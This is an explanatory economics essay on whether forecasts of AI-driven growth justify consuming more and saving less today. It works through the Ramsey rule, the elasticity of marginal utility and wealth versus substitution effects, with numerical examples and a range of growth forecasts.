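# Does Expected AI-Driven Growth Justify Consuming More Now Rather Than Saving?

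## Why might a richer future be a reason to save less today?

A household that saves buys less now so that it can buy more later, usually with interest. A whole economy saves when it uses some of its labour and materials to build machines, houses and laboratories instead of things that people use up at once. How much to save depends partly on how rich people will be when they spend the savings. Many people who work on artificial intelligence expect it to make the world several times richer within a few decades. If they are right, a dollar saved today will go to someone who needs it much less than its present owner does, which looks like a reason to save less.

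The argument is clearest in utilitarian terms. Utilitarians hold that the best action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. To compare two saving plans, a utilitarian estimates how much well-being people get from their consumption each year, then adds up the years. Saving more is better if it adds more well-being later than it takes away now. The same method applies to one person's lifetime and to successive generations, although across generations the people who give up consumption are not the ones who benefit.

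The calculation depends on marginal utility, the gain in well-being from one more unit of consumption. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises. An extra $1,000 a year may pay for heating in a poor household but only a slightly better hotel room in a rich one. The elasticity of marginal utility, written η (the Greek letter eta), is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one percent. If η is the same at every level of consumption, marginal utility is proportional to consumption raised to the power −η. A tenfold rise in consumption would then reduce marginal utility to about 32 percent of its present level if η is 0.5, 10 percent if η is 1, and 1 percent if η is 2. Economists disagree about which value is right.

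People often confuse this number with pure time preference, or δ (delta), the yearly rate at which someone discounts future well-being only because it is in the future. If δ is 0.7 percent, well-being a hundred years from now counts about half as much as well-being today. Someone who sets δ at zero cares about people in 2126 exactly as much as about people now, but can still think that a dollar will do less good in 2126 because its owner will be rich.

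The argument for saving less then runs as follows.

1. People in the future will consume more than people do now.
2. The more someone consumes, the less a further unit adds to that person's well-being.
3. Well-being in the future counts for no more than equal well-being today.
4. So a unit of consumption does more good now than the same unit would do later, and people should consume more now than they would if the future were no richer, unless saving pays enough to make up the difference.

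Whether saving is worthwhile depends largely on the return. If people will be ten times richer and η is 1, a unit saved today has to grow to ten units by then to break even. It has to grow to about three units if η is 0.5, and to a hundred if η is 2. Economists write the yearly break-even return as r = δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person.

### Ramsey, Tullock and Baumol

The mathematical treatment of the problem began when Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He added together enjoyments at different dates and weighted them equally, calling it "ethically indefensible" to give later ones less weight. Earlier utilitarians had thought much the same. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, finds the attitude already in David Hume and Jeremy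 Bentham, who both saw that people favour the near over the remote and wanted government to counteract the habit. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness".

Ramsey supposed that there is a highest level of well-being that an economy can provide or approach, which he called Bliss, and that a nation should save to move towards it. If the nation consumes one more pound this year, it gains the marginal utility of that pound but reaches Bliss a little later. At the right rate of saving, this gain equals the loss from the delay, which means that yearly saving multiplied by marginal utility equals the gap between Bliss and present well-being. Ramsey applied the rule to a family with £500 a year, using a made-up utility scale on which Bliss is 8 and spending £200 gives 3, a gap of 5. At £200, one more pound adds about a sixtieth of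 a unit, and multiplying that by £300 of saving also gives 5. The family should therefore spend £200 and save £300, which Ramsey remarked was far more than people would ordinarily recommend.

Behind that figure lies an assumption that matters a great deal here. Ramsey allowed for no new inventions except those that accumulated wealth itself brings about. He had excluded growth independent of saving, meaning growth that arrives whatever people save today. He came back to the point in a short passage and found that inventions work in opposite directions. They may create new needs, which people can meet better if they have saved beforehand, and that is a reason to save more. They also make future income easier to come by, and that is a reason to save less. The present argument about AI takes up his remark about easier income and attaches much larger numbers to it. (Ramsey also took the size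 of the future population as given, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains, so in his theory saving affects how well later people live and never how many of them there are.)

Few of Ramsey's Cambridge colleagues were convinced. According to *Ramsey's theory of National Saving* (Gaspard, 2003), economists forgot the paper for about thirty-five years and returned to it in the 1960s, when optimal growth became fashionable. Economists were also debating in that decade whether governments should invest more than private savers would, for the sake of future generations. Gordon Tullock objected in 1964 that those generations will be wealthier than the present one. William Baumol made the same objection in 1968, arguing that extra saving for richer descendants takes from the poor to give to the rich.

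Tullock and Baumol's objection does not depend on the claim that future well-being matters less, so even someone who shares Ramsey's view of discounting has to take it seriously. But it is incomplete because it leaves out the return on savings. Giving a poor person's dollar to a rich person lowers total well-being if the rich person receives only a dollar. If η were 1, however, taking one dollar from a poor person to give twenty to someone ten times richer would raise total well-being. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much richer the descendants will be and on the return on saving.

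### How much richer?

Growth in the United States has long been about 2 percent a year. Explosive growth means that world output grows by 30 percent a year or more. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

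People in the AI industry often predict growth near the upper end. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists several examples. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of growth of 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, tells people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited internal company models in which US output rises from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). That is about 10 percent a year over four years, and Clark conceded that it sounds "very outlandish".

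Some economic models give similar rates. The economist Tom Cunningham's compendium, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), includes a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI can do all human work within 20 years and growth reaches about 18 percent. In a model built by the research group Epoch AI, growth may pass 20 percent once AI performs 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and 30 percent once it performs 50 to 70 percent. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the speed of this surprised its staff. Growth is so fast in such models because firms can copy AI workers as quickly as they can build the computers to run them, while human workers are scarce and their numbers grow slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

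Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. They doubt that one will happen soon. Growth above 10 percent within the next 10 to 15 years is in their view "extremely unlikely", and they offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, while stressing that the uncertainty is enormous. For double-digit growth, they argue, several things must all hold together:

- automation has to spread quickly through the entire economy;
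- people must go on spending heavily on the things that machines have learned to make;
- firms must find buyers for the output and invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value;
- AI must take over research and so make technology itself advance explosively.

They have also bet money on a weaker claim, that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

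The most detailed case for slow growth rests on bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that computing power became about 100 million times cheaper in the half-century after 1970 while the US economy kept growing at 2 percent. Jones argues that production consists of tasks that depend on one another, so the tasks that machines do badly limit total output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, had made an early version of this argument, based on Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises fast tend to shrink as a share of the economy, and the slow ones come to determine overall growth.

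Jones and Tonetti (2026) pursue this idea, which they call "weak links", in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a working paper released in November. In their March 2026 draft, whose numbers they marked as preliminary, they estimated that output would rise by only about 18 percent if machines became infinitely productive at half of all the work that people now do, equal to a third of the economy. Growth reached just 2.5 percent by 2075 when they projected past patterns of automation forward, but it passed 6 percent by 2030 and came close to 10 percent by 2040 when they assumed that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

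The 18 percent depends on how easily more of one task can stand in for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution among tasks (a different quantity from η), which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. With 0.5, output in the same thought experiment rises by half, and with 0.75 it more than triples. AI optimists and economists disagree mainly over how serious these bottlenecks are, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti. The historical record supports the economists so far, but it is weaker evidence about machines that could do every task, because no bottleneck would then remain. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth in that case.

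The argument for saving less applies even without explosive growth. The table gives the marginal utility of consumption 15 years from now, as a percentage of today's, if consumption per person grows steadily at the rate shown.

| Growth per year | Consumption after 15 years | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 71% | 50% | 25% |
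| 10% | 4.2 times | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| 18% | 12 times | 29% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 51 times | 14% | 2% | 0.04% |

If η is 1 and growth is 4.7 percent a year, which is within the range that Moll and Imas think reasonable, a unit of consumption in 15 years would be worth half of what it is worth now. Ordinary growth of 2 percent already reduces its value by a quarter. AI therefore strengthens a reason to save less that has applied for generations, but that reason becomes overwhelming only at the higher growth rates.

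However, the forecasts are of total output, while the argument is about the consumption of whoever will spend the savings, and output can grow while that person's consumption falls. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of 18 percent growth, wages fall by about 85 percent. Someone who lives on wages and owns nothing would be poorer in that future, so premise 1 would be false for them.

### Three questions about saving

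Saving one more unit is worthwhile if the return makes up for the lower marginal utility of the person who will receive it, given what people already plan to save.

The share of income to save depends on the whole plan for saving over time, so a high return on the next unit saved does not settle it. Ramsey found that if a nation does not discount the future, the amount it should save out of a given income does not depend on the interest rate, so long as that rate is above zero. A higher return makes each saved pound more productive, but it also means that the nation needs to save fewer pounds to reach a given level of wealth.

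The commentary *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* notes that Ramsey asked how much people ought to save, which may be more or less than they actually do by a utilitarian standard. Bentham thought that his fellow citizens saved too little and blamed their irrational preference for the present. Interest rates and share prices result from what savers and investors actually do, so they can indicate how much growth those people expect, but a utilitarian needs a further argument to determine how much to save.

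## How does the Ramsey rule turn a growth forecast into a required return?

The Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, can be derived by considering a very small change to a consumption plan. Someone consumes one unit less this year, lends it out, and consumes the proceeds next year, leaving consumption in every other year unchanged. The required return is the interest rate at which total well-being stays the same. Ramsey used the same reasoning when he equated the advantage of consuming a little more now with that of consuming it a moment later with interest.

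### Deriving the rule

Let c be consumption this year, and suppose consumption next year will be higher by the growth rate g. Marginal utility is proportional to c^(−η).

1. Giving up one unit this year costs c^(−η) of well-being.
2. The saver receives 1 + r units next year. Consumption has risen to c(1 + g) by then, so each unit adds only c^(−η) × (1 + g)^(−η).
3. Pure time preference reduces the weight of next year's well-being, so the gain has to be divided by 1 + δ.
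4. The loss equals the gain when c^(−η) = (1 + r) × c^(−η) × (1 + g)^(−η) / (1 + δ).
5. Cancelling c^(−η) leaves 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η.
6. If the rates are small, the right-hand side is very close to 1 + δ + ηg, so r is very close to δ + ηg.

With δ at 1 percent, η at 1.5 and growth of 2 percent, the equation in step 5 gives 4.05 percent and the short formula gives 4 percent. The short formula is exact if growth and interest compound continuously instead of once a year.

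The required return does not depend on the present level of consumption, because c cancels. A clerk and a millionaire with the same η and δ require the same return if they expect their consumption to grow at the same rate.

In the formula, δ compensates the saver for waiting itself, and ηg for the fall in marginal utility. Both r and g are rates after inflation. If the saver expects to become poorer, g is negative and the required return may be too. A worker whose consumption will shrink by 3 percent a year, with η at 1.5 and δ at 1 percent, has reason to save even if the savings lose up to 3.5 percent a year.

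Ramsey warned against confusing a discount rate for utility with a discount rate for money. Anyone who can freely borrow and lend at 3 percent will be equally pleased with £100 now and £103 in a year, since they can exchange either for the other. This holds even if they give well-being in both years the same weight.

The economist Christian Gollier reaches the rule without calculus. Gollier (2024), in *Discounting*, imagines a rich man, Croesus, who consumes twice as much as a poor man, John. A policy would take one dollar from John and give x dollars to Croesus. How large must x be before people who do not know which of the two they will be would accept it? Suppose they settle on four. Now let John be a person alive today and Croesus a person alive in 35 years, by which time an economy growing at 2 percent a year has doubled its consumption. An investment for Croesus's benefit must then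 turn one dollar into four over 35 years, which takes a return of about 4 percent a year. The Ramsey rule gives the same figure, because an exchange rate of four to one between people whose consumption differs by a factor of two means that η is 2, and 2 × 2 percent is 4 percent. (Gollier, like Ramsey, sets δ at zero.)

### Required returns at different growth rates

The table applies the formula with δ at 1 percent. Its last row uses the exact equation for yearly compounding.

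| Growth of consumption per year | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6% | 8.5% | 11% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 16% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 46% | 61% |
| 30%, compounded yearly | 15.2% | 31.3% | 49.7% | 70.7% |

The choice of η changes the required return by at most three percentage points at 2 percent growth, but by up to 45 points at 30 percent growth. People who agree that AI will bring explosive growth may therefore disagree much more about saving than people who expect ordinary growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in an essay on AI and interest rates, use the η = 1 column, where a rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent, known with certainty, raises the rate from 3 to 31 percent.

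The short formula becomes unreliable at 30 percent growth because it ignores compounding. With η at 2, a year of such growth divides marginal utility by 1.3 × 1.3, or 1.69, but the formula treats it as 1.6. The short formula therefore gives a required return of 61 percent a year, while the exact calculation gives 70.7 percent. Over ten years, a dollar would have to grow to $117 at the first rate and $210 at the second. The short formula still gives the right answer if growth is first converted to a continuous rate, which is 26.2 percent for growth of 30 percent a year. At 10 percent growth, the two methods never differ by much more than one percentage point in the range shown, which is small compared with the uncertainty about η.

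### A thousand dollars for ten years

Suppose a saver puts $1,000 into a safe investment that pays 2.77 percent a year above inflation. Ten-year TIPS, US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation, offered that much in late November 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Pay 2.77% Above Inflation. Here's How Dividend Stocks Compare*). After ten years the saver has 1,000 × 1.0277^10, or about $1,314 at today's prices.

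The value of those dollars depends on how rich the saver has become. With η at 1.5 and no pure time preference, if the saver's consumption grows by 2 percent a year, it will be 22 percent higher after ten years, and an extra dollar will then add 74 percent as much well-being as it would today. The $1,314 is therefore worth as much to the saver as about $976 today. That is slightly less than $1,000, so the saver loses by waiting, but a small decrease in η would reverse the result. With η at 1, the $1,314 is worth as much as $1,078 today.

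If consumption grows by 10 percent a year, it will be 2.6 times as high in ten years, and a dollar will then add only 24 percent as much well-being as a dollar does today. The same $1,314 would be worth about 315 of today's dollars. To break even, the saver would have to receive about $4,180, far more than a bond paying 2.77 percent provides. Adding pure time preference of 1 percent a year lowers this value to $285 and the earlier one to $884.

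The yield had risen to 2.95 percent by 3 December, as Lange reported in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026), and at that rate the investment is worth $994 with 2 percent growth and $320 with 10 percent. These figures assume that the saver pays no tax and reinvests each interest payment at the original rate, which may not be possible. Such details would change the figures only a little, which matters little to someone confident of 10 percent growth but could decide the question for someone who expects 2 percent.

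### Why the rule does not give a saving rate

The saver in this example is deciding about $1,000, a small part of ten years' consumption. The rule holds for small changes like this one to an existing plan. A large change also alters g, the growth rate in the formula. Someone who saves much more will consume less now and more later, which raises g and therefore the required return.

Suppose someone who consumes $50,000 a year considers saving half of it. With η at 1.5, giving up the last dollar reduces their well-being 2.8 times as much as giving up the first, because by then they are living on $25,000. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* raises this difficulty for choices between generations, arguing that the part of the discount rate that comes from marginal utility is appropriate only for very small changes in individual wealth.

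The same process works in reverse. A person who is certain of 10 percent income growth, and who can borrow as well as lend at 2.77 percent, should move consumption towards the present. Each shift raises consumption now and lowers it later, until planned consumption grows by only about 1.8 percent a year. At that growth rate the required return is 2.77 percent, so shifting more would bring no gain. Few people could borrow that much, so the practical advice for most would be to stop saving, though this would still leave them well short of satisfying the rule.

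A plan that satisfies the rule every year can still be a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rule determines how fast consumption should grow but not the level at which it should start. Suppose a fund of $1 million always earns 5 percent, with η at 2 and no pure time preference. The rule, rearranged as g = (r − δ)/η, requires spending to grow by 2.5 percent a year. If spending starts at $30,000, the fund will be empty after about 72 years. If it starts at $20,000, the fund will grow faster than spending forever, and people could have consumed more in every year. The right starting point is $25,000, half of the fund's first-year income. Finding it requires two further conditions. The money must not run out, and people must not save more than future spending will ever require (economists call this second condition the transversality condition).

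### Uncertain growth

These calculations treat growth as known, but uncertainty about it lowers the required return on a safe investment. In the simplest case, where yearly growth varies randomly around a mean with standard deviation σ, the rule becomes r = δ + ηg − ½η²σ². The last term is subtracted because marginal utility rises more when consumption falls short of the forecast than it falls when consumption exceeds the forecast by the same amount. People therefore have a reason to save in case they turn out poor, which economists call precautionary saving. Ordinary fluctuations have little effect. With Gollier's figures of 2 percent growth, a 3 percent standard deviation and an η of 2, the required return drops from 4 to 3.82 percent. The effect is much larger when people do not know which long-run path the economy is on, as is usually the case with forecasts about AI. Suppose the saver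 with $1,000 thinks that growth of 2 percent and growth of 10 percent for the whole decade are equally likely. The $1,314 is then worth about $646, the average of $976 and $315, compared with $548 if growth of 6 percent were certain. The required return falls from 9.1 to 7.4 percent, which is still far above 2.77 percent, so in this case uncertainty weakens the argument for consuming more but does not overturn it.

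### The return available

The Ramsey rule turns a growth forecast into the return a saver requires, but whether to save also depends on the return the saver can get. The next table repeats the ten-year decision for several safe returns, again with η at 1.5 and no pure time preference.

| Safe return after inflation | $1,000 becomes | Value today if consumption grows 2% a year | Value today if consumption grows 10% a year |
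|---|---|---|---|
| 2.77% | $1,314 | $976 | $315 |
| 8% | $2,159 | $1,604 | $517 |
| 15% | $4,046 | $3,006 | $968 |
| 20% | $6,192 | $4,601 | $1,482 |

The last column assumes 10 percent growth throughout, but the saver should consume the money if the return is 2.77 percent and invest it if the return is 20 percent. At about 15.4 percent, the two choices are equally good. If AI raises the available return as much as the required return, the case for consuming more at the margin disappears, no matter how rich people become.

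In the economy of the $1 million fund, people save half their income and consumption grows by 2.5 percent a year. Suppose AI makes capital more productive, raising its return from 5 percent to 12. The best plan is still to save half, but consumption will grow by 6 percent a year. Someone who saw only the new growth forecast would calculate a required return of 12 percent, compare it with the old return of 5, and wrongly conclude that people should save much less. The faster growth comes from the higher return on capital, which still equals the required return.

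Returns on shares and safe assets may also move apart. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 to over 20 percent. A person whose own consumption grew by 11 percent a year in that economy would have strong reason not to hold safe bonds. Shares are harder to judge because both their average return and their risk are high.

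A risky asset's required return depends on whether it pays more in good times or bad. Gollier compares payments a hundred years from now, all with the same average value, in a world with a 10 percent chance of permanent economic decline. A guaranteed payment requires a return of only 0.29 percent a year. One that arrives mostly if the economy grows requires 2.49 percent, because it goes to people who are already rich. One that arrives mostly in the decline is worth buying even at an average loss of 1.4 percent a year. Likewise, shares that do well only if their owner's other income rises sharply because of AI must offer a higher average return than a safe bond, while an investment that pays off when AI has taken the owner's job can offer a lower one.

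Safe real interest rates in Western countries averaged about 1 percent over the past century or so, and Gollier asks why people saved so much at that rate for descendants who turned out to be so much wealthier. By the calculation that gave a required return of 3.82 percent, they should have consumed more. But if they had reason to fear a 1 percent chance each year that consumption would halve, the required return was only 0.71 percent, and their saving was about right. Similarly, a saver who expects rapid AI-driven growth but also sees a small chance of ruin may require a much lower safe return than the growth forecast alone would suggest.

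## Why does it matter whether the elasticity of marginal utility is above or below one?

A saver can decide what to do with one more dollar by comparing the required return with the available return, but how much to consume in total depends on how growth will reach the saver. AI might raise income regardless of how much people save, through higher wages or a public dividend, for example, or it might raise the return on savings. Extra future income is a reason to consume more now at any value of η. A higher return is a reason to consume more now if η is above one and less if η is below one.

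### An example with two dates

Suppose someone has 100 units of wealth to divide between consumption now and consumption at one later date, and gives well-being at both dates the same weight. Savings earn no interest, and there is no other income. Because marginal utility falls as consumption rises, the best plan is to consume 50 now and 50 later.

Now suppose this person learns that they will receive 100 units at the later date whatever they save. They now have 200 units in total and can still move them between the dates one for one, so the best plan is to consume 100 at each date. Present consumption doubles and saving falls from 50 to zero. This holds for any η above zero, because anyone whose marginal utility falls as they consume more will want equal consumption at both dates when saving earns no interest. If they kept saving 50, they would consume 50 now and 150 later, and the last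 unit saved would add only a third as much well-being as consuming it now if η is 1, or a ninth as much if η is 2.

The same reasoning lies behind the permanent income hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as *MA Macroeconomics Notes* (Whelan, 2014) explains, consumption today depends on present assets and the present value of all expected labour income. If the later income were 300, the best plan would be to borrow 100 and consume 200 at each date. But someone who cannot borrow would only stop saving, as they would with a forecast of 100.

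Suppose instead that there is no later income, but each unit saved becomes four units. The best plan now depends on η.

The exact form of the Ramsey rule, with 1 + r = 4 and δ = 0, implies that later consumption should be 4^(1/η) times present consumption, c. Later consumption must also equal 4 × (100 − c), the amount the person's savings grow to, so c = 100 / (1 + 4^(1/η − 1)).

With η at 2, the person should consume about 67 units now, up from 50. With η at 1, they should still consume 50. With η at 0.5, they should consume only 20 and save the other 80, which will grow to 320.

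To see why the threshold is one, suppose the person still saves 50. Each saved unit now buys four units of later consumption instead of one, so later consumption is four times as high and its marginal utility falls to 4^(−η) of its old level. The last unit saved is therefore worth 4 × 4^(−η) times as much as before. If η is 1, the two changes cancel and the old plan is still best. If η is 2, the last unit is worth a quarter as much, so the person is saving too much. If η is 0.5, it is worth twice as much, so the person should save more.

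### Wealth and substitution effects

A higher return makes savers richer over their lifetimes, because the same savings will buy more later. Being richer leads them to consume more now, which is called the wealth effect (or, in some textbooks, the income effect). A higher return also increases the reward for waiting, which leads them to consume less now. This is called the substitution effect.

A thought experiment separates the two effects. Suppose the return rises to four and we take away just enough wealth that the person can still afford the old plan of 50 units now and 50 later. Fifty units later now cost only 12.5 units today, so the old plan costs 62.5 and we take away the other 37.5. Any change in present consumption then comes only from the higher reward for waiting. If we give the 37.5 units back, the resulting rise in consumption is the wealth effect.

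| | η = 2 | η = 1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present consumption when a saved unit returns 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Substitution effect | −8.3 | −18.75 | −37.5 |
| Wealth effect | +25 | +18.75 | +7.5 |
| Present consumption when a saved unit returns 4 | 66.7 | 50 | 20 |

A person with a high η dislikes uneven consumption and will not postpone much consumption even for a large reward. They also bring forward most of any gain in wealth. A person with a low η does the reverse. Economists often measure this willingness to move consumption between dates by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which is 1/η in the standard model, so an η above one means an EIS below one. With an EIS of 2, a 1 percent rise in the amount returned on each saved unit raises the ratio of later to present consumption by about 2 percent.

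When the extra 100 units arrive regardless of saving, the reward for waiting has not changed, so there is no substitution effect. Only the wealth effect remains, and it always raises present consumption. By contrast, when the gain comes from a return of four on saving and η is 1, later consumption rises from 50 to 200 but the best level of present consumption does not change. So a forecast that AI will make someone four times richer is not enough to determine what that person should do.

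### Savers who also expect wages

Most people who save also expect to earn wages later. A higher interest rate lowers the present value of those wages, because a smaller sum invested today would grow to the same amount. In the example, 100 units of later income are worth 100 today if each saved unit returns one, but 25 if it returns four. The table shows how much the person consumes now if they start with 100 units and the two kinds of growth occur separately or together.

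| Later income | Return on a saved unit | η = 2 | η = 1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 4 | 67 | 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 4 | 83 | 62.5 | 25 |

How someone should respond to news that AI will raise returns depends on whether they already expected later income. A person who expected none, and who learns of the income and the higher return together, should consume more now if η is above about 0.77. A person who already expected the 100 units, and learns only of the higher return, should consume less now at any η. They had planned to consume all of their present wealth, so the higher return gives them a reason to save but doesn't increase what they could consume under their existing plan.

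Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2022), in *Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, give the general condition for two dates. A small rise in the return lowers a saver's present consumption if η is less than 1 plus the ratio of the present value of later income to savings. Without later income, this threshold is 1, as in the simple example. If later wages are worth as much today as the savings, it is 2. A saver in that position with an η of 1.5, the value used in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, should consume less if the return rises slightly. Borrowers should consume less at any η, because a higher interest rate makes them poorer as well as rewarding them for waiting.

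The ratio also changes as the return rises. Someone with 100 units now and 60 later would consume 80 now and save 20 if savings earned nothing, which puts the threshold at 4. When each saved unit returns four, the later 60 units are worth 15 today, and with η at 2 the threshold falls to about 1.6. A person with that η would consume less as the return began to rise, then more as it rose further. For large changes in the return, it is safer to calculate the whole plan than to rely on the initial threshold.

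Flynn and colleagues extend the analysis to many periods and to uncertain returns. For people who live on their investments alone, and whose attitudes to risk and waiting do not change with wealth, the threshold is again an EIS of exactly one. Like higher interest rates, higher average returns, safer returns and a wider choice of investments all raise present consumption if the EIS is below one and lower it if the EIS is above one. The same is true of changes that benefit business owners, such as more productive technology or lower wage bills, both of which AI might bring.

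They also find that the EIS, not risk aversion, determines the direction of the response. The standard model cannot show this because a single parameter, η, sets both. The threshold at one should fit older and wealthier households best, since wages make up little of their wealth, and it is least reliable for young workers.

### Savers with no final date

A foundation or a family line may plan for an indefinite future. Suppose it lives entirely on its investments, which always earn r. By the Ramsey rule, its consumption should grow at (r − δ)/η a year. If it consumes a constant fraction m of its wealth each year, the wealth grows at r − m, and consumption grows at the same rate. The two growth rates must be equal, so

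m = r − (r − δ)/η = [δ + (η − 1)r]/η.

This fraction, consumption out of wealth, is yearly consumption divided by total wealth. Johns Hopkins University's *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility* derives the same formula as an approximation for yearly periods. (CRRA utility has a constant η.) The return r appears twice in the formula. The first r in the middle expression is the wealth effect, since a higher return allows a higher payout, and the r inside the brackets is the substitution effect. The two effects cancel when η is 1, so the saver consumes a fraction δ of wealth each year whatever the return.

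The saving rate is the share of income that is not consumed. For someone whose only income is the return on their wealth, it is (r − m)/r, or (r − δ)/(ηr). The table shows what happens if δ is 2 percent and the return doubles from 4 to 8 percent.

| | η = 2 | η = 1 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption out of wealth, r = 4% | 3% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Consumption out of wealth, r = 8% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
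| Saving rate, r = 4% | 25% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Saving rate, r = 8% | 37.5% | 75% | 93.75% |

When η is 2, a higher return can raise both consumption and the share of income saved. Someone with $1 million has an income of $40,000 at the lower return, of which they consume $30,000 and save $10,000. At the higher return they have an income of $80,000, consume $50,000 and save $30,000. Their consumption rises by two thirds, and their saving rate rises from 25% to 37.5%. So "consume more" and "save a larger share of your income" can both be right advice for the same person. People who disagree about whether AI should make people "save less" may be disagreeing because some mean consuming more and others mean saving a smaller share of income.

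The saving rate rises with the return at any η, as long as δ is above zero. If δ is zero, the saving rate is 1/η at any return, so the owners of the $1 million fund, whose η is 2, should save half their income.

These saving rates apply once the higher return has begun. People who know of it in advance may change their consumption before their income changes. Suppose the saver with η at 2 learns that the return will be 4 percent for ten more years and 8 percent after that, and that the market value of their assets does not change on the news. They should immediately raise consumption from 3 to about 4.3 percent of wealth. Their wealth still earns only 4 percent, so their saving rate will be negative at first. After ten years it will be 37.5 percent.

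How long the higher return lasts matters just as much. According to *Risk and Consumption*, a set of lecture notes that uses a method by John Campbell and Gregory Mankiw, how much people consume out of their wealth depends on the sum of all expected future returns, with distant ones counting somewhat less. The notes multiply this sum by 1 − 1/η, which is positive if η is above one and negative if it is below. In their example, a rise in the return that fades by a tenth each year has nearly eight times as much effect as an equal rise that lasts only a year. A brief AI investment boom would therefore give savers little reason to consume more or less, even if returns were very high.

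### Wages over a long future

Over a long horizon, the effect of interest rates on the present value of wages can be larger than the wealth and substitution effects combined. If wages grow at a constant rate forever, their present value is roughly this year's wage divided by the interest rate minus the wage growth rate. If wages grow 2 percent a year, a rise in the interest rate from 4 to 8 percent cuts their present value from 50 to about 17 times this year's wage.

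For a worker with no other wealth, an η of 2 and a δ of 2 percent, the share of wealth consumed each year rises from 3 to 5 percent, but the wealth shrinks so much that consumption falls from 1.5 times the yearly wage to 0.83 times. An example from Johns Hopkins University, also with η at 2, shows the reverse: a fall in the interest rate from 4 to 3 percent raises consumption from 2 to 3.5 times labour income. The economist Lawrence Summers made this point in 1981. These changes are unrealistically large, since hardly anyone can borrow enough to consume 3.5 times their wage. Their direction is more credible, particularly for workers who already have some savings and can adjust without borrowing.

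AI might also change how fast wages grow. If wage growth rose from 2 to 6 percent while the interest rate rose from 4 to 8, the present value of wages would stay the same because the gap between the two rates would not change. The change in the worker's consumption would then depend only on the share of wealth consumed each year, and the threshold would return to one. Consumption would rise from 1.5 to 2.5 times the yearly wage if η is 2, stay equal to the wage if η is 1, and fall from 0.75 to 0.25 times the wage if η is 0.8. If AI instead lowered wages and raised interest rates, as it might if machines replaced most workers, both changes would reduce the present value of future wages, giving the worker reason to consume less even at an η well above one.

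### When there is no best plan

With η below one, a higher return lowers consumption out of wealth, and the formula reaches zero when r = δ/(1 − η). At or above this critical return, a saver with no final date has no best plan. If δ is 2 percent, the critical return is 10 percent for an η of 0.8 and 4 percent for an η of 0.5. If δ is zero, the critical return is also zero, so the saver has no best plan at any positive return that lasts forever.

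The reason is that waiting a little longer always increases total well-being. Suppose η is 0.8, δ is 2 percent and the return is 12 percent. If a saver postpones any plan that gives a finite amount of well-being by one year, she consumes nothing this year, but every amount in the plan is then 12 percent larger. Well-being is proportional to consumption raised to the power 0.2, so each year of the plan provides about 2.3 percent more well-being. Pure time preference takes away about 2 percent for the one-year delay, so the total rises by about 0.3 percent.

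The saver can improve each new plan in the same way. But someone who postpones forever never consumes anything, which is the worst possible plan. This cannot happen when η is one or above, because a single year without consumption would be infinitely bad and no later gain could make up for it.

Put another way, the saver wants consumption to grow faster than wealth can. Under the Ramsey rule, desired consumption growth in this case is 12.5 percent a year, which wealth earning 12 percent cannot sustain forever. According to Johns Hopkins University, the infinite-horizon model requires desired consumption growth to be lower than the interest rate. Some of the required returns calculated earlier break this condition. With η at 0.5 and δ at 1 percent, for example, growth of 10 percent requires a return of 6 percent. That figure is meaningful for a decade of fast growth, but not if both rates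 continue forever.

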